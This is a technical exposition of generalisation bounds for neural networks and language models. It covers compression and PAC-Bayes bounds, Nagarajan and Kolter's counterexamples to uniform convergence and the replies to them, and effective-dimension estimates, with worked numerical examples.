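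### When examples outnumber weights

Counting works better when there are many examples per weight. If each of $p$ weights takes $b$ bits, the class has at most $2^{pb}$ members, and the main term of the finite-class bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,b\ln2}{2n}}.$$

With 60,000 examples and 32-bit weights, this bound reaches 1 at about 5,400 weights. A hidden layer of seven units exceeds that limit on MNIST images, which have 784 pixels. Storing each weight in 4 bits raises the limit to about 43,000 weights.

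Language models are different because their training sets contain far more tokens than the models have weights. For a fixed amount of computation, a model with too few weights cannot fit the text well, while one with too many leaves too little computation for training. The best compromise according to the Chinchilla scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs, is about 20 tokens per weight. If each token counts as an independent example, the term for 4-bit weights is

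$$\sqrt{\frac{4\ln2}{2\times20}}\approx0.26.$$

This value is the same for a million weights and a trillion, because only the ratio matters. Even with 32-bit weights it is 0.74.

The class cannot memorise its training set at twenty tokens per weight. Twenty random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 contain 312 bits, but one weight stores only 4 bits. By contrast, the 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels contain about 166,000 bits, and the small Inception network's 32-bit weights can store 53 million.

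However, the figure of 0.26 assumes that the tokens in a text are independent and that the loss has an upper limit. Neither is true for language models with the usual loss. The bound also applies to the model with 4-bit weights, which may predict worse than the original. Treating whole documents as the examples would make independence more plausible, but language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents.

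### A bound for dependent tokens

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) handles the dependence between tokens by keeping the text before each token fixed. It compares the loss on the actual next token with the expected loss on a token drawn from the true distribution given the same preceding text. Given that text, each difference has mean zero, even though the tokens depend on each other. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's argument to such sequences. With compressed versions of the models, this gave non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B.

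Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, improve this method with an inequality that takes into account how much the losses vary. Let $C\approx(p/n)\,b\ln2$ be the information stored in the weights per training token, and let $V$ be the vocabulary size. Their bound on the gap between the expected loss of the modified model and the training loss of the original has four terms:

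$$C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt C+\sqrt{2C}+(\hat R_q-\hat R).$$

$\Sigma$ measures how much the losses on individual tokens differ from those expected under the model's own predictions. If the differences are small, the main term is proportional to $C$ instead of $\sqrt C$, which tightens the bound when $C$ is small.

To limit the loss, Finzi and colleagues mix the model's predictions with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. If the guess has a weight of 0.1 and there are 50,000 tokens, every token has a probability of at least 0.000002, so the loss is at most 13.1 nats. (A nat is 1.44 bits.) The term $\sqrt{2C}$ accounts for the loss that this mixing adds. The last term is the measured difference between the training loss of the model with low-precision weights, $\hat R_q$, and that of the original, $\hat R$.

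Their worked example has 3-bit weights, 20 tokens per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, so $C$ is about 1/9. The four terms are roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, or 1.8 nats in total. Azuma's inequality would give about 2.6 nats for the main term alone. Since the training loss is around 2 nats, the expected loss is at most about 3.8 nats, the same as guessing uniformly among about 45 tokens. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary has a loss of about 11 nats, so the bound is far from vacuous.

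They also evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of openly available language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. They chose checkpoints with about 20 training tokens per weight and rounded the weights to 4 bits. The rounding failed for the largest model, so they left it out. For the others, the bound improved as the models grew. Their fitted curve for $\Sigma$ falls from about 0.67 at 100 million weights to 0.39 at a billion, and the loss from rounding also fell. But with 4-bit weights the other two terms add up to about 2 nats at every size, so most of the bound does not improve with scale.

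These two terms would shrink if larger models stored less information per token. To estimate the information in a model, Finzi and colleagues imagine a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits the training text token by token, compressing each token with the current model, and both then train their models on it in the same way. The receiver ends up with both the text and the trained model. The total length of the transmission, minus the length of the text when compressed with the final model, is therefore an estimate of the information in the model. It equals the loss on each token during training minus the final loss, summed over all tokens.

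For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights, so the information per token falls as models and datasets grow together. At the sizes tested, the estimate was larger than the simple count of 4 bits per weight. According to the fitted curves, it becomes the smaller of the two somewhere between 20 and 30 billion weights. The argument takes the shape of the training curve as given and does not explain why models learn so little information per token.

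The theorem bounds the loss on new tokens only when they follow contexts from the training set. It does not bound the loss on new documents, where the contexts are also new, or measure the quality of text the model writes.

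## Whether uniform convergence itself is at fault

Many bounds for image classifiers are vacuous because their classes include networks that memorise random labels, or because their norm limits grow with the amount of data. A better choice of class might avoid both problems, but Nagarajan and Kolter argue that sometimes no choice gives a useful bound. They construct learners with almost no generalisation gap for which every two-sided uniform convergence bound is close to 1, however small the class.

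### The smallest possible class

A uniform bound needs to cover only the predictors that the learner might return. Theorists therefore tighten bounds by excluding predictors that training never produces, for instance by limiting the weight norms. Nagarajan and Kolter exclude as many as possible, keeping only the predictors that the algorithm returns on data from the actual distribution $D$. Since a bound may fail with probability $\delta$, they also discard the datasets that would loosen the bound most, up to a total probability of $\delta$.

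Let $T$ be the set of datasets that remain, let $F_T$ contain the predictors that the algorithm returns on them, and write $\hat R_S(f)$ for the empirical risk of $f$ on the dataset $S$. The tightest algorithm-dependent bound is

$$\inf_{T:\,\Pr(S\in T)\ge1-\delta}\;\sup_{f\in F_T}\;\sup_{S\in T}\;|R(f)-\hat R_S(f)|.$$

Any two-sided uniform bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$ for a class containing the learner's outputs is at least this large. Nobody can calculate this number in practice, because it depends on $D$. But if it is close to 1, no better description of the class can bring such a bound well below 1.

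The two suprema are separate, so the definition also tests a predictor learned from one dataset on all the other datasets in $T$. The discarded datasets must be the same for every predictor. If each predictor does badly on a few different datasets, their combined probability may exceed $\delta$, which is too much to discard.

### A linear example

Each label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input has two parts. The signal part is $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$ and $n$ is the number of training examples. The noise part has $p$ independent normal coordinates with mean 0 and variance $32/p$, so its squared length is close to 32. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step, which adds $y_ix_i$ to the weights for each training example. Its signal weights become $2nu$, and its noise weights become the sum of the training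 examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

The signal contributes $2nu\cdot2u=4$ to every margin. A training point's own noise is also part of the weights, so it adds its squared length, about 32, to that point's margin. The noise of the other examples adds a random amount with mean 0 and variance $1{,}024\,n/p$. With $p=1{,}000n$, its standard deviation is about 1.

| Point | Signal | Own noise | Other examples' noise | Typical margin |
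|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training point | 4 | 32 | ±1 | 36 |
| Training point with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | ±1 | −28 |
| Fresh point | 4 | none | ±1 | 4 |

The classifier gets every training point right. It gets a fresh point wrong only if the random part falls about four standard deviations or more below its mean, which has a probability of about 0.00004, so the generalisation gap is tiny.

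Reversing the noise in every input of the training set $S$, while leaving the signals and labels alone, gives a dataset $\bar S$. The classifier learned from $S$ gets every point of $\bar S$ wrong. Yet $\bar S$ is a typical dataset, because normal noise is symmetric around zero and independent of the label, so a random dataset and its reversal have the same distribution.

No choice of $T$ avoids this. With $\delta=0.05$, at most 5% of datasets lie outside $T$ and at most 5% have their reversal outside $T$, so both $S$ and $\bar S$ are in $T$ for at least 90% of datasets. For almost all of these, the classifier learned from $S$ has population error near 0 and empirical error 1 on $\bar S$, so the tightest bound is nearly 1. The same argument works for any $\delta$ up to 1/4.

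As in the earlier example with orthogonal inputs, the norm-based bound does not shrink as $n$ grows, because the learned weights have length $6\sqrt n$. Here it stays at about 1.9. The theorem shows that no other property of the weights can single out a better class, because $F_T$ can consist entirely of predictors with negligible population error and still give a bound near 1. Nagarajan and Kolter extend the result to bounds that assign a different value to each predictor. They also show that no choice of margin in the ramp loss brings the guarantee on the error rate below 1/2.

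### Two spheres

To test whether ordinary training produces the same effect, Nagarajan and Kolter drew points uniformly from two spheres centred at the origin in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units to tell which sphere a point came from. They used stochastic gradient descent on between about 4,000 and 65,000 examples, with the same stopping rule as in their MNIST experiments.

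The test error fell roughly like $1/\sqrt n$. But when every training point was moved along its radius to the other sphere and its label changed to match, the network got all of the moved points wrong, even with about 60,000 of them. Since both distributions are uniform, the moved dataset is again as likely as the original, and the rest of the argument is the same as in the linear example.

A moved point is only 0.1 away from the training point it came from, while two random points on these spheres are typically at least 1.4 apart. Plots show the decision boundary bending around the training points far enough to put the nearest point of the other sphere on the wrong side. Near random test points, the boundary usually stays between the spheres. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore conjecture that stochastic gradient descent on large networks generally finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale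 but has many small distortions, whose positions depend on the training set. The distortions occupy too little of the input space to affect test error, but they can make a uniform bound useless.

The effect depends on the radius of the outer sphere and the size of the network. When the outer sphere had radius 2, the network classified both the test points and the moved points perfectly, so the argument no longer applied. A network that is too small for the number of examples gets fewer of the moved points wrong.

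### What the result covers

The theorem is about constructed problems, and its extension to deep networks in general is a conjecture. Nagarajan and Kolter also say that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

Later accounts sometimes drop these limits. According to the 2026 survey by Leroux and colleagues, Nagarajan and Kolter prove that every uniform bound over a set fixed in advance must be vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain models that memorise random noise. The theorem does not state this, and its proof does not involve memorising random labels. The general claim is also false, since a fixed class of networks with 1,000 4-bit weights has a finite-class margin of about 0.15 with 60,000 examples. In his 2021 thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan says the failure occurs in some example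 settings. Chatterjee and Zielinski read the result as a strong argument that methods based on uniform convergence are unlikely to explain generalisation, but this is their judgement of the methods' prospects, not a theorem.

The most important limit is that the result applies only to two-sided bounds. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that the large gap in these examples is in the harmless direction, since a good predictor has high empirical error on an unlucky dataset. A guarantee of good performance only has to exclude the opposite case, in which a bad predictor has low empirical error. In the linear example, all predictors in a suitable $F_T$ have negligible population error, so the one-sided gap $R(f)-\hat R_S(f)$ is never more than negligible.

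That observation cannot prove generalisation, because it assumes the small population errors that the bound is meant to establish. The standard tools do not give a non-circular version either. Twice the Rademacher complexity is an upper bound on the mean of the largest gap in either direction. In the linear example with $\delta=0.05$, the mean of the largest gap in the harmless direction is about 0.95 or more, so the complexity of $F_T$ is at least about 0.47. Any covering bound proved by symmetrisation is therefore vacuous or nearly so, even if it is one-sided. Nagarajan and Kolter show that the usual ways of deriving PAC-Bayes bounds for a single network have the same problem.

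### Bounding a nearby predictor

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the counterexample but apply uniform convergence to a different predictor. Let $\hat f$ be the learned predictor and $q$ a surrogate, which may depend on the data and may be random. Adding and subtracting the surrogate's risks gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\hat f)-\hat R(\hat f)]=\mathbb{E}[R(\hat f)-R(q)]+\mathbb{E}[R(q)-\hat R(q)]+\mathbb{E}[\hat R(q)-\hat R(\hat f)].$$

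The middle term is the surrogate's generalisation gap, and uniform convergence over the possible surrogates can bound it. The other two terms measure how much replacing $\hat f$ with $q$ changes the population risk and the empirical risk, and they need separate arguments.

In the linear example, a natural surrogate keeps the signal weights and sets the noise weights to zero. It gives every point a margin of exactly 4, so both of its risks are 0 and the last two terms vanish. Its signal weights are $2nu$ for every dataset, so the surrogate class has only one member. The first term is the learned classifier's population error of 0.00004, found by directly calculating how often the noise outweighs the signal. Uniform convergence is almost unnecessary here, but it would matter more if the learner had to estimate the signal direction from noisy examples.

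Nagarajan and Kolter had already considered this simplified classifier. They pointed out that a bound for it does not fully explain why the original generalises, and that no uniform bound can be extended from one to the other. The decomposition is consistent with this, since it uses a separate calculation to connect the two classifiers.

Negrea and colleagues also show how to construct a surrogate when none is obvious. They discard some information about the training data and define $q$ as a random choice among the predictors that the algorithm might have returned given what remains. On average, $q$ then has the same population risk as $\hat f$, so the first term is zero.

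They test the recipe on a discrete version of the counterexample. Inputs are strings of $2d$ random bits, and the learner is right everywhere except on the exact opposites of its training inputs. The dataset of opposites plays the role of $\bar S$, so uniform convergence fails. To build the surrogate, they replace the first $k$ bits of every training input with new random bits. The new input rarely matches the original, so the error on the opposites falls from 1 for the learner to about $2^{-k}$ for the surrogate. With 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, replacing 30 bits gives a bound on the expected gap of about 0.00001.

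If the surrogate did not depend on the training data at all, the argument would be circular. The surrogate's own gap would average zero, and the last term would equal the gap that the decomposition was supposed to bound. A useful surrogate must discard enough information about the data for uniform convergence to work, while still fitting the training data well. The method is therefore a way to organise a proof, and applying it to a trained deep network still requires finding such a surrogate.

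### Predictors that fit the data exactly

Another reply keeps the learned predictor but requires the bound to hold for fewer predictors. In 2020 Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro proposed bounding the population risk only for members of a class that interpolate the sample, meaning that their training loss on it is zero. The classifier learned from $S$ gets all of $\bar S$ wrong, so the bound does not cover it when $\bar S$ is the sample, and the reversal argument no longer works. The idea is old for noiseless problems, and the finite-class bound for predictors without training errors is one example.

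The restriction is not enough on its own. In the linear example, the predictor that uses only the noise weights classifies every training point correctly, with a margin of about 32, but does no better than guessing on fresh points. Its weights have a smaller norm than those of the learned classifier, so any norm limit that admits the learned classifier also admits this predictor. The largest population error among interpolating predictors in the class is therefore at least 1/2.

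For linear regression the approach does work, even with noisy labels. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, assume normally distributed inputs with mean zero and labels $y=w^*\cdot x$ plus normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The loss is the squared error. For large $n$ and any $B\ge\|w^*\|$, they prove that with high probability every interpolating $w$ of length at most $B$ satisfies

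$$R(w)\le(1+\eta)\,\frac{B^2\,\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}{n},$$

where $\eta$ tends to 0 as $n$ grows.

The leading constant of 1 is essential, because fitting noise requires long weight vectors. If the inputs vary in many more than $n$ directions, in a suitable sense, the shortest interpolating vector has length at most about $\|w^*\|+\sigma\sqrt{n/\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}$. Substituting this for $B$ gives

$$\Big(\sigma+\|w^*\|\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2/n}\Big)^2,$$

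which approaches $\sigma^2$, the lowest risk that any predictor can have, if $\|w^*\|^2\,\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2/n$ tends to 0.

Suppose that $n=10{,}000$ and $\|w^*\|=\sigma=1$. One input direction with variance 1 carries the whole signal, and a million weak directions have a combined variance of 99. The shortest interpolating vector then has length at most about 11, and the leading term of the bound is 1.21. The lowest possible risk is 1, and always predicting zero has a risk of 2. An extra factor of 2 would raise the leading term to 2.42, which is above the risk of predicting zero. The general bound in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* has nearly the same form, but its larger constant and logarithms make it too weak here.

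These figures omit the corrections that vanish as $n$ grows. Koehler and colleagues prove their more precise version with a constant of at most 66, and if the constant is that large, the theorem does not yet apply at 10,000 examples. The result is about rates, and its proof depends on normally distributed inputs. They know of no reason why the bound should fail for other distributions, but they leave that case open. The theorem does show that uniform convergence can sometimes explain how a predictor fits noise exactly and still generalises.

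### Bounds that depend only on the output

Bartlett and Long prove a negative result for the same shortest interpolating vector. They consider bounds on the excess risk that depend only on the learned predictor, the number of examples $n$ and the confidence parameter $\delta$. Such a bound must hold for every distribution in a broad family with light tails, and must not get much worse when the amount of data increases by up to a factor of two. When $\delta$ is small, for any such bound and most values of $n$, there are well-behaved normal distributions of inputs for which the true excess risk is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, but the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2.

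The proof compares two cases. In the first, inputs come from a continuous distribution in a very high dimension, so no input occurs twice. In the second, they come from a finite list whose length is a constant multiple of $n$, so new inputs often repeat training inputs. The learner fits noisy labels exactly in both cases. Memorising the noise does no harm in the first case, but it keeps the excess risk above a positive constant in the second.

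The learned vector depends only on the distinct inputs and the average label at each one. Bartlett and Long choose the label noise so that this vector has the same distribution in both situations, provided the sample sizes are suitably random. A bound that holds in the second situation must be large there, so it is equally large in the first, where the true risk is low.

The theorem rules out such bounds whether or not their proofs use uniform convergence, but it does not rule out bounds that use more information. Koehler and colleagues explain that their result is compatible with the theorem because the excluded bounds can use neither the noise level nor the fact that the training error is zero. Their own theorem also assumes normally distributed inputs, which excludes the finite list.

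### Bounds that ignore the distribution or the algorithm

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, study bounds that can use the whole training set as well as the learned predictor. They show that if the class has VC dimension $d$ and there are at most $d/2$ examples, no such bound can be tight (close to the true population risk) for every algorithm and distribution. Any estimate of the population error must sometimes be wrong by about 1/8 or more.

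A bound computed only from the sample and the learned mapping cannot be tight in every case. Suppose a school has $2n$ students, and an algorithm sees $n$ of them and returns a mapping from IDs to even or odd birthdays that fits this sample. The mapping may be right about the whole school, because the algorithm always returns this mapping and it happens to be true. Or it may be right only about the sampled students and no better than a coin toss on the rest, which gives an expected error of at least 1/4 over the whole school. The sample and the mapping are the same in both cases, so the bound is too, and it cannot be within 1/8 of both errors. A valid upper bound has to allow for the second case and is therefore loose in the first.

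The failure extends beyond one contrived pair of algorithm and distribution. If an estimate is accurate for the algorithms that return the true labelling, it is inaccurate for roughly half of all combinations of a labelling and an algorithm that makes no training errors. However, most of these labellings are random, unlike those in real tasks. A bound can still be tight for the labellings that occur in practice if it is loose for the others. The weighted union bound does this because it is tighter for predictors that were assigned a large share of $\delta$ in advance.

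Knowing the learning algorithm helps in estimating its error, but does not always make an accurate estimate possible. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns certain parts of a rich class well, no estimate of its error can be accurate on every distribution, even given a full description of the algorithm. Their example uses parity functions, which output whether the number of ones among a fixed subset of the input bits is odd. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose the algorithm returns a parity from a certain family whenever one fits the data. With fewer examples than input bits, a member of the family can also fit data produced by a parity outside it. It may therefore be impossible to tell from the data whether the true parity is in the family, in which case the algorithm's error is 0, or outside it, in which case the error is 1/2.

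In a version with 11 labels, the error is either 0 or about 0.91. Any estimate of the error misses by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4 for some true function, whereas choosing between the two values by coin toss would miss half the time. Gastpar and colleagues note that neural networks can represent parities, and that gradient descent provably learns some of them with specific network designs.

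In experiments, too, no measure has worked in every setting. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and compared over 40 complexity measures, some from bounds and some from practice. Several failed unexpectedly, while others looked promising. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction of change in the generalisation error in at least one experimental setting. Most correctly predicted the effect of changing the training set size, so not all measures show the growth with $n$ that Nagarajan and Kolter observed. Gastpar and colleagues regard their theorem as a partial explanation for the failures, but it does not prove that any particular bound is loose for a particular network.

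They also acknowledge disagreement about which published bounds the theorems cover, and about whether tightness in every case matters. They recommend that a bound for large networks either name the distributions for which it is tight or make assumptions about the algorithm that rule out the conflict with learning.

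## What bounds that say something have changed

A covering-number bound adds the same amount to the training error of every predictor in a class, so that amount must be large enough for the worst one. Most bounds that are non-vacuous for neural networks instead add an amount specific to each predictor. This amount is small if a probability distribution fixed before seeing the data puts enough weight on or near the predictor.

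### From covers to prior mass

Call this distribution the prior $\pi$, and let $B(f,\varepsilon)$ be the set of predictors within $\varepsilon$ of $f$. The inverse mass $1/\pi(B(f,\varepsilon))$ is the average number of random draws from the prior needed to land within $\varepsilon$ of $f$. A covering number is essentially the best limit on this quantity that a single prior can guarantee for the whole class. With covers whose members belong to the class,

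$$N(2\varepsilon)\le\inf_\pi\sup_{f\in F}\frac1{\pi(B(f,\varepsilon))}\le N(\varepsilon).$$

For the right inequality, let $\pi$ give equal weight to the members of a smallest cover. Every ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains at least one of them, so its mass is at least $1/N(\varepsilon)$. For the left inequality, take a largest packing at scale $2\varepsilon$. The balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around its members do not overlap, so their masses sum to at most 1, and the lightest ball has mass at most $1/N(2\varepsilon)$.

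Li and Xu keep the prior but drop the supremum, so only the ball around the learned predictor matters. They call $\ln(1/\pi(B(f,\varepsilon)))$ the pointwise dimension of $f$. For thresholds on 1,000 points at scale 0.05, equal weights on the ten cover patterns give every threshold a pointwise dimension of $\ln10\approx2.3$. If the first pattern gets half the weight and the other nine share the rest equally, the pointwise dimension falls to 0.7 for thresholds near the first pattern and rises to 2.9 for the others. The uneven prior therefore helps only if the learned threshold is near the first pattern.

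### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". In a PAC-Bayes bound, the learner returns a distribution $Q$ over predictors, called the posterior, and draws a new predictor from it for each prediction. The bound depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $Q$ from the prior $\pi$, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\ln(Q(f)/\pi(f))$, which is zero if the data did not change the distribution. The proof averages over the prior instead of adding up failure probabilities as a union bound does.

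1. For a fixed $f$ and $\lambda>0$, Hoeffding's lemma gives $\mathbb{E}_S\,e^{\lambda(R(f)-\hat R(f))}\le e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}$. The prior does not depend on the sample, so the inequality still holds after averaging over $f\sim\pi$.
2. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the prior average of $e^{\lambda(R(f)-\hat R(f))}$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}/\delta$.
3. Jensen's inequality gives $\mathbb{E}_Q\varphi\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)+\ln\mathbb{E}_\pi e^\varphi$ for any $Q$ and any function $\varphi$. Taking $\varphi=\lambda(R-\hat R)$,

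$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[R(f)-\hat R(f)\big]\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}\lambda+\frac\lambda{8n}.$$

The single event in step 2 covers every $Q$, so the learner can choose $Q$ after seeing the data. But $\lambda$ must be fixed in advance. *Bound to Disagree* uses a version without $\lambda$, due to David McAllester and Andreas Maurer:

$$\mathbb{E}_QR(f)\le\mathbb{E}_Q\hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

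To get a bound for one fixed predictor $f$, Li and Xu let $Q$ be the prior restricted to $B(f,\varepsilon)$. The divergence is then exactly $\ln(1/\pi(B(f,\varepsilon)))$. If the distance limits how much two predictors' generalisation gaps can differ, replacing the random predictor by $f$ costs at most $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ satisfies

$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+\frac54\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left\{\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac1{\pi(B(f,\varepsilon))}+\ln\frac{k_n}\delta}{2n}}\right\},$$

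where $k_n=\lceil\log_2(4\sqrt n)\rceil+1$ is the number of values of $\lambda$ that the proof tries. This is the one-cover bound with the covering number replaced by the inverse mass of one ball. With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, a ball of radius 0.01 and prior mass $e^{-1{,}000}$ gives a margin of 0.13.

The L1 distance on the sample is not enough here, for the same reason that a cover on the sample could not control population risks directly. Adding the L1 distance under $D$ is enough, but we then can't measure the ball exactly because $D$ is unknown.

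Dziugaite and Roy avoided the problem by keeping the predictor random, using normal distributions over the weights for both prior and posterior. If both have standard deviation $\sigma$ in every weight and their centres are $w_0$ and $w$, the divergence is $\|w-w_0\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. With $\|w-w_0\|=10$, $\sigma=0.1$ and 60,000 examples, the divergence is 5,000 and the margin is 0.20.

The number of weights does not appear in this formula, but it affects the bound through the total length of the noise. With a million weights and $\sigma=0.1$, that length is about 100, ten times the distance between the centres, and the network must still classify the training set well with the noise added. The bounds of 16% to 22% on two-class MNIST therefore apply to the average error of noisy networks, not the error of the original network. Unlike a test score, they help explain why the network generalises,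 because they show that training reached a region where large random changes to the weights increase the error only slightly.

### Compression bounds

Another way to handle a single predictor is to give it prior mass directly. Fix a code for predictors before seeing the data, and give more weight to those with shorter descriptions. This is the weighted union bound, with each predictor's share of $\delta$ set by its description length. If the learned predictor takes $C$ bits and the loss has range 1, then

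$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+2\ln C+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The term $2\ln C$ accounts for marking where the description ends. The inequality holds for all describable predictors at once, so it applies regardless of the training method.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues used such a bound for their compressed GPT-2. In fine-tuning, only the change to the weights needs to be described, provided the base model was fixed without using the sample.

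Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply this to Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about four billion weights. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model answers a prompt and a program checks the answer, for example by running unit tests. The model samples its words at random, so its reward on a given prompt is random even when its weights are fixed. To separate this randomness from the model, they add noise from a fixed distribution to the model's score for each token and pick the token with the highest total. With suitable noise, this gives exactly the usual sampling probabilities, and the answer becomes a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the weights.

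They first train a teacher with a fairly large adapter, a set of added weights. A student with a tiny adapter then learns to match the teacher's word probabilities on text the student generates. The tiny adapter has 16 numbers in each of 249 places, 3,984 in total, and the final step rounds each number to one of five values. For mathematics, encoding the rounded numbers takes 7,642 bits. Listing the five values takes another 80 bits, and recording the number of values, chosen from ten options, takes 4, for a total of 7,726 bits.

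With 456,285 prompts, the numerator under the square root is $7{,}726\ln2+2\ln7{,}726+\ln60\approx5{,}377$, where $\ln60$ comes from dividing the 5% failure probability among three events. The square root is 0.077. Zhu and colleagues multiply it by 1.125 to allow for having only 64 sampled answers per prompt, which gives 0.086. Measuring accuracy on a random 4,096 of the prompts adds 0.022, so the guaranteed accuracy is 0.109, or about 11 percentage points, below the measured accuracy. The factor 1.125 is unnecessary, because each prompt's average score over its 64 answers lies between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to these averages directly.

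The same calculation for all four subjects gives margins that match the range of 6 to 11 percentage points Zhu and colleagues report.

| Subject | Prompts | Bits | Margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.109 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.077 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.083 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.060 |

The guaranteed accuracies are 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy. A held-out test with 4,096 prompts would have a margin of only 0.019, but the compression bound also shows that the mathematics adapter cannot have improved by storing answers, because it contains only one bit for every 59 training prompts.

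This reason applies only to the student. The teacher is more accurate, but its adapter takes about 15,000 times as many bits. The student keeps 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. Using a standard adapter for the student made the bounds for the same base model vacuous. The guarantee also requires the base model to be independent of the prompts. Many of the prompts come from public datasets, and if Qwen3.5-4B's training text included them, the prior depended on the sample and the proof does not apply.

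### Effective dimension from learned features

Li and Xu try to bound the prior mass around a network without compressing it or adding noise. They estimate how many other weight settings give nearly the same outputs as the trained weights.

Change $W$ to $W'$ one layer at a time. Let the columns of $F_{l-1}$ be the inputs that layer $l$ of the trained network receives for the $n$ examples. Changing this layer's weights changes its output, before the activation function, by $(W'_l-W_l)F_{l-1}$, and the later layers stretch this change by at most some factor $M_l$. Adding up the $L$ layers gives

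$$\|\text{change in outputs}\|^2\le L\sum_{l=1}^LM_l^2\,\|(W'_l-W_l)F_{l-1}\|^2.$$

Changing the weights in directions that the features do not use does not affect the outputs. If the features occupy only a few directions, a large set of weights gives nearly the same outputs, and the ball around the trained network can have large prior mass.

The prior cannot know in advance which directions the learned features will use. Li and Xu therefore build it in two stages, first drawing a random subspace for each layer and then drawing weights from that subspace. Coming close to the right subspace costs about as much as coming close to the right weights inside it. If $d_l$ is the number of units in layer $l$, the total is roughly

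$$\sum_{l=1}^L(d_l+d_{l-1})\cdot\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{r_l}\ln\frac{8\rho^2\lambda_{l,k}}{n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\lambda_{l,k}$ are the eigenvalues of $LM_l^2F_{l-1}F_{l-1}^\top$, which measure how large the features are along each direction, and $\rho$ is proportional to the length of the whole weight vector. The effective rank $r_l$ counts the eigenvalues with $\rho^2\lambda_{l,k}\ge n\varepsilon^2/2$. Li and Xu call the total the Riemannian dimension. The factors $M_l$ can still be products of later layers' norms, but they now appear only inside a logarithm and in the cut-off for the rank. Since $M_l$ enters squared, even $M_l=10^{15}$ adds only about 69 to each logarithm if the features really have low rank.

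On MNIST, this dimension fell from 64 million to 48 million as the seven variable layers widened from 64 to 4,096 units, while the number of weights rose almost twentyfold. On CIFAR-10, the dimension rose slightly from ResNet-20 to ResNet-32 and then fell as the networks got deeper. The table shows the smallest and largest network of each kind.

| Network | Weights | Effective dimension | $\sqrt{\text{weights}/n}$ | $\sqrt{\text{dimension}/n}$ |
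|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, width 64 | 6.0 million | 64 million | 10 | 33 |
| MNIST, width 4,096 | 115 million | 48 million | 44 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 0.27 million | 8.8 million | 2.3 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | 2.6 million | 5.9 | 7.2 |

Even the smallest values of the dimension give square-root terms of about 28 on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10, before adding $\varepsilon$ and multiplying by an unspecified constant. The dimension would have to be 600, about 80,000 times smaller, for the MNIST term to fall to 0.1. The dimension is hundreds of times smaller than the VC estimate for the widest MNIST network, but it exceeds the number of weights in 12 of the 13 networks.

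Most of the dimension comes from the early layers. In the widest MNIST network, the second layer's inputs have an effective rank of 2,048, the maximum possible, and the third layer's have 1,009 out of 2,048. The inputs to the last seven layers have effective ranks between 12 and 59 out of 4,096. If we multiply each effective rank by $d_l+d_{l-1}$ and ignore the logarithms, the first three layers account for over nine tenths of the total.

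The downward trend is better evidence than the values themselves, but it also has weaknesses. Li and Xu choose $\varepsilon$ separately for each network, and a coarser scale lowers the dimension without making the network simpler. For ResNet-110, the effective rank of the input layer is 0 out of 3,072. According to the formula, setting that layer's weights to zero would then change the outputs by less than $\varepsilon$, so at that scale the trained network is indistinguishable from a constant predictor. For ResNet-20, every listed rank is exactly one eighth of the layer's dimension, which is the largest rank the memory-saving random projection can return, so the true ranks may be higher.

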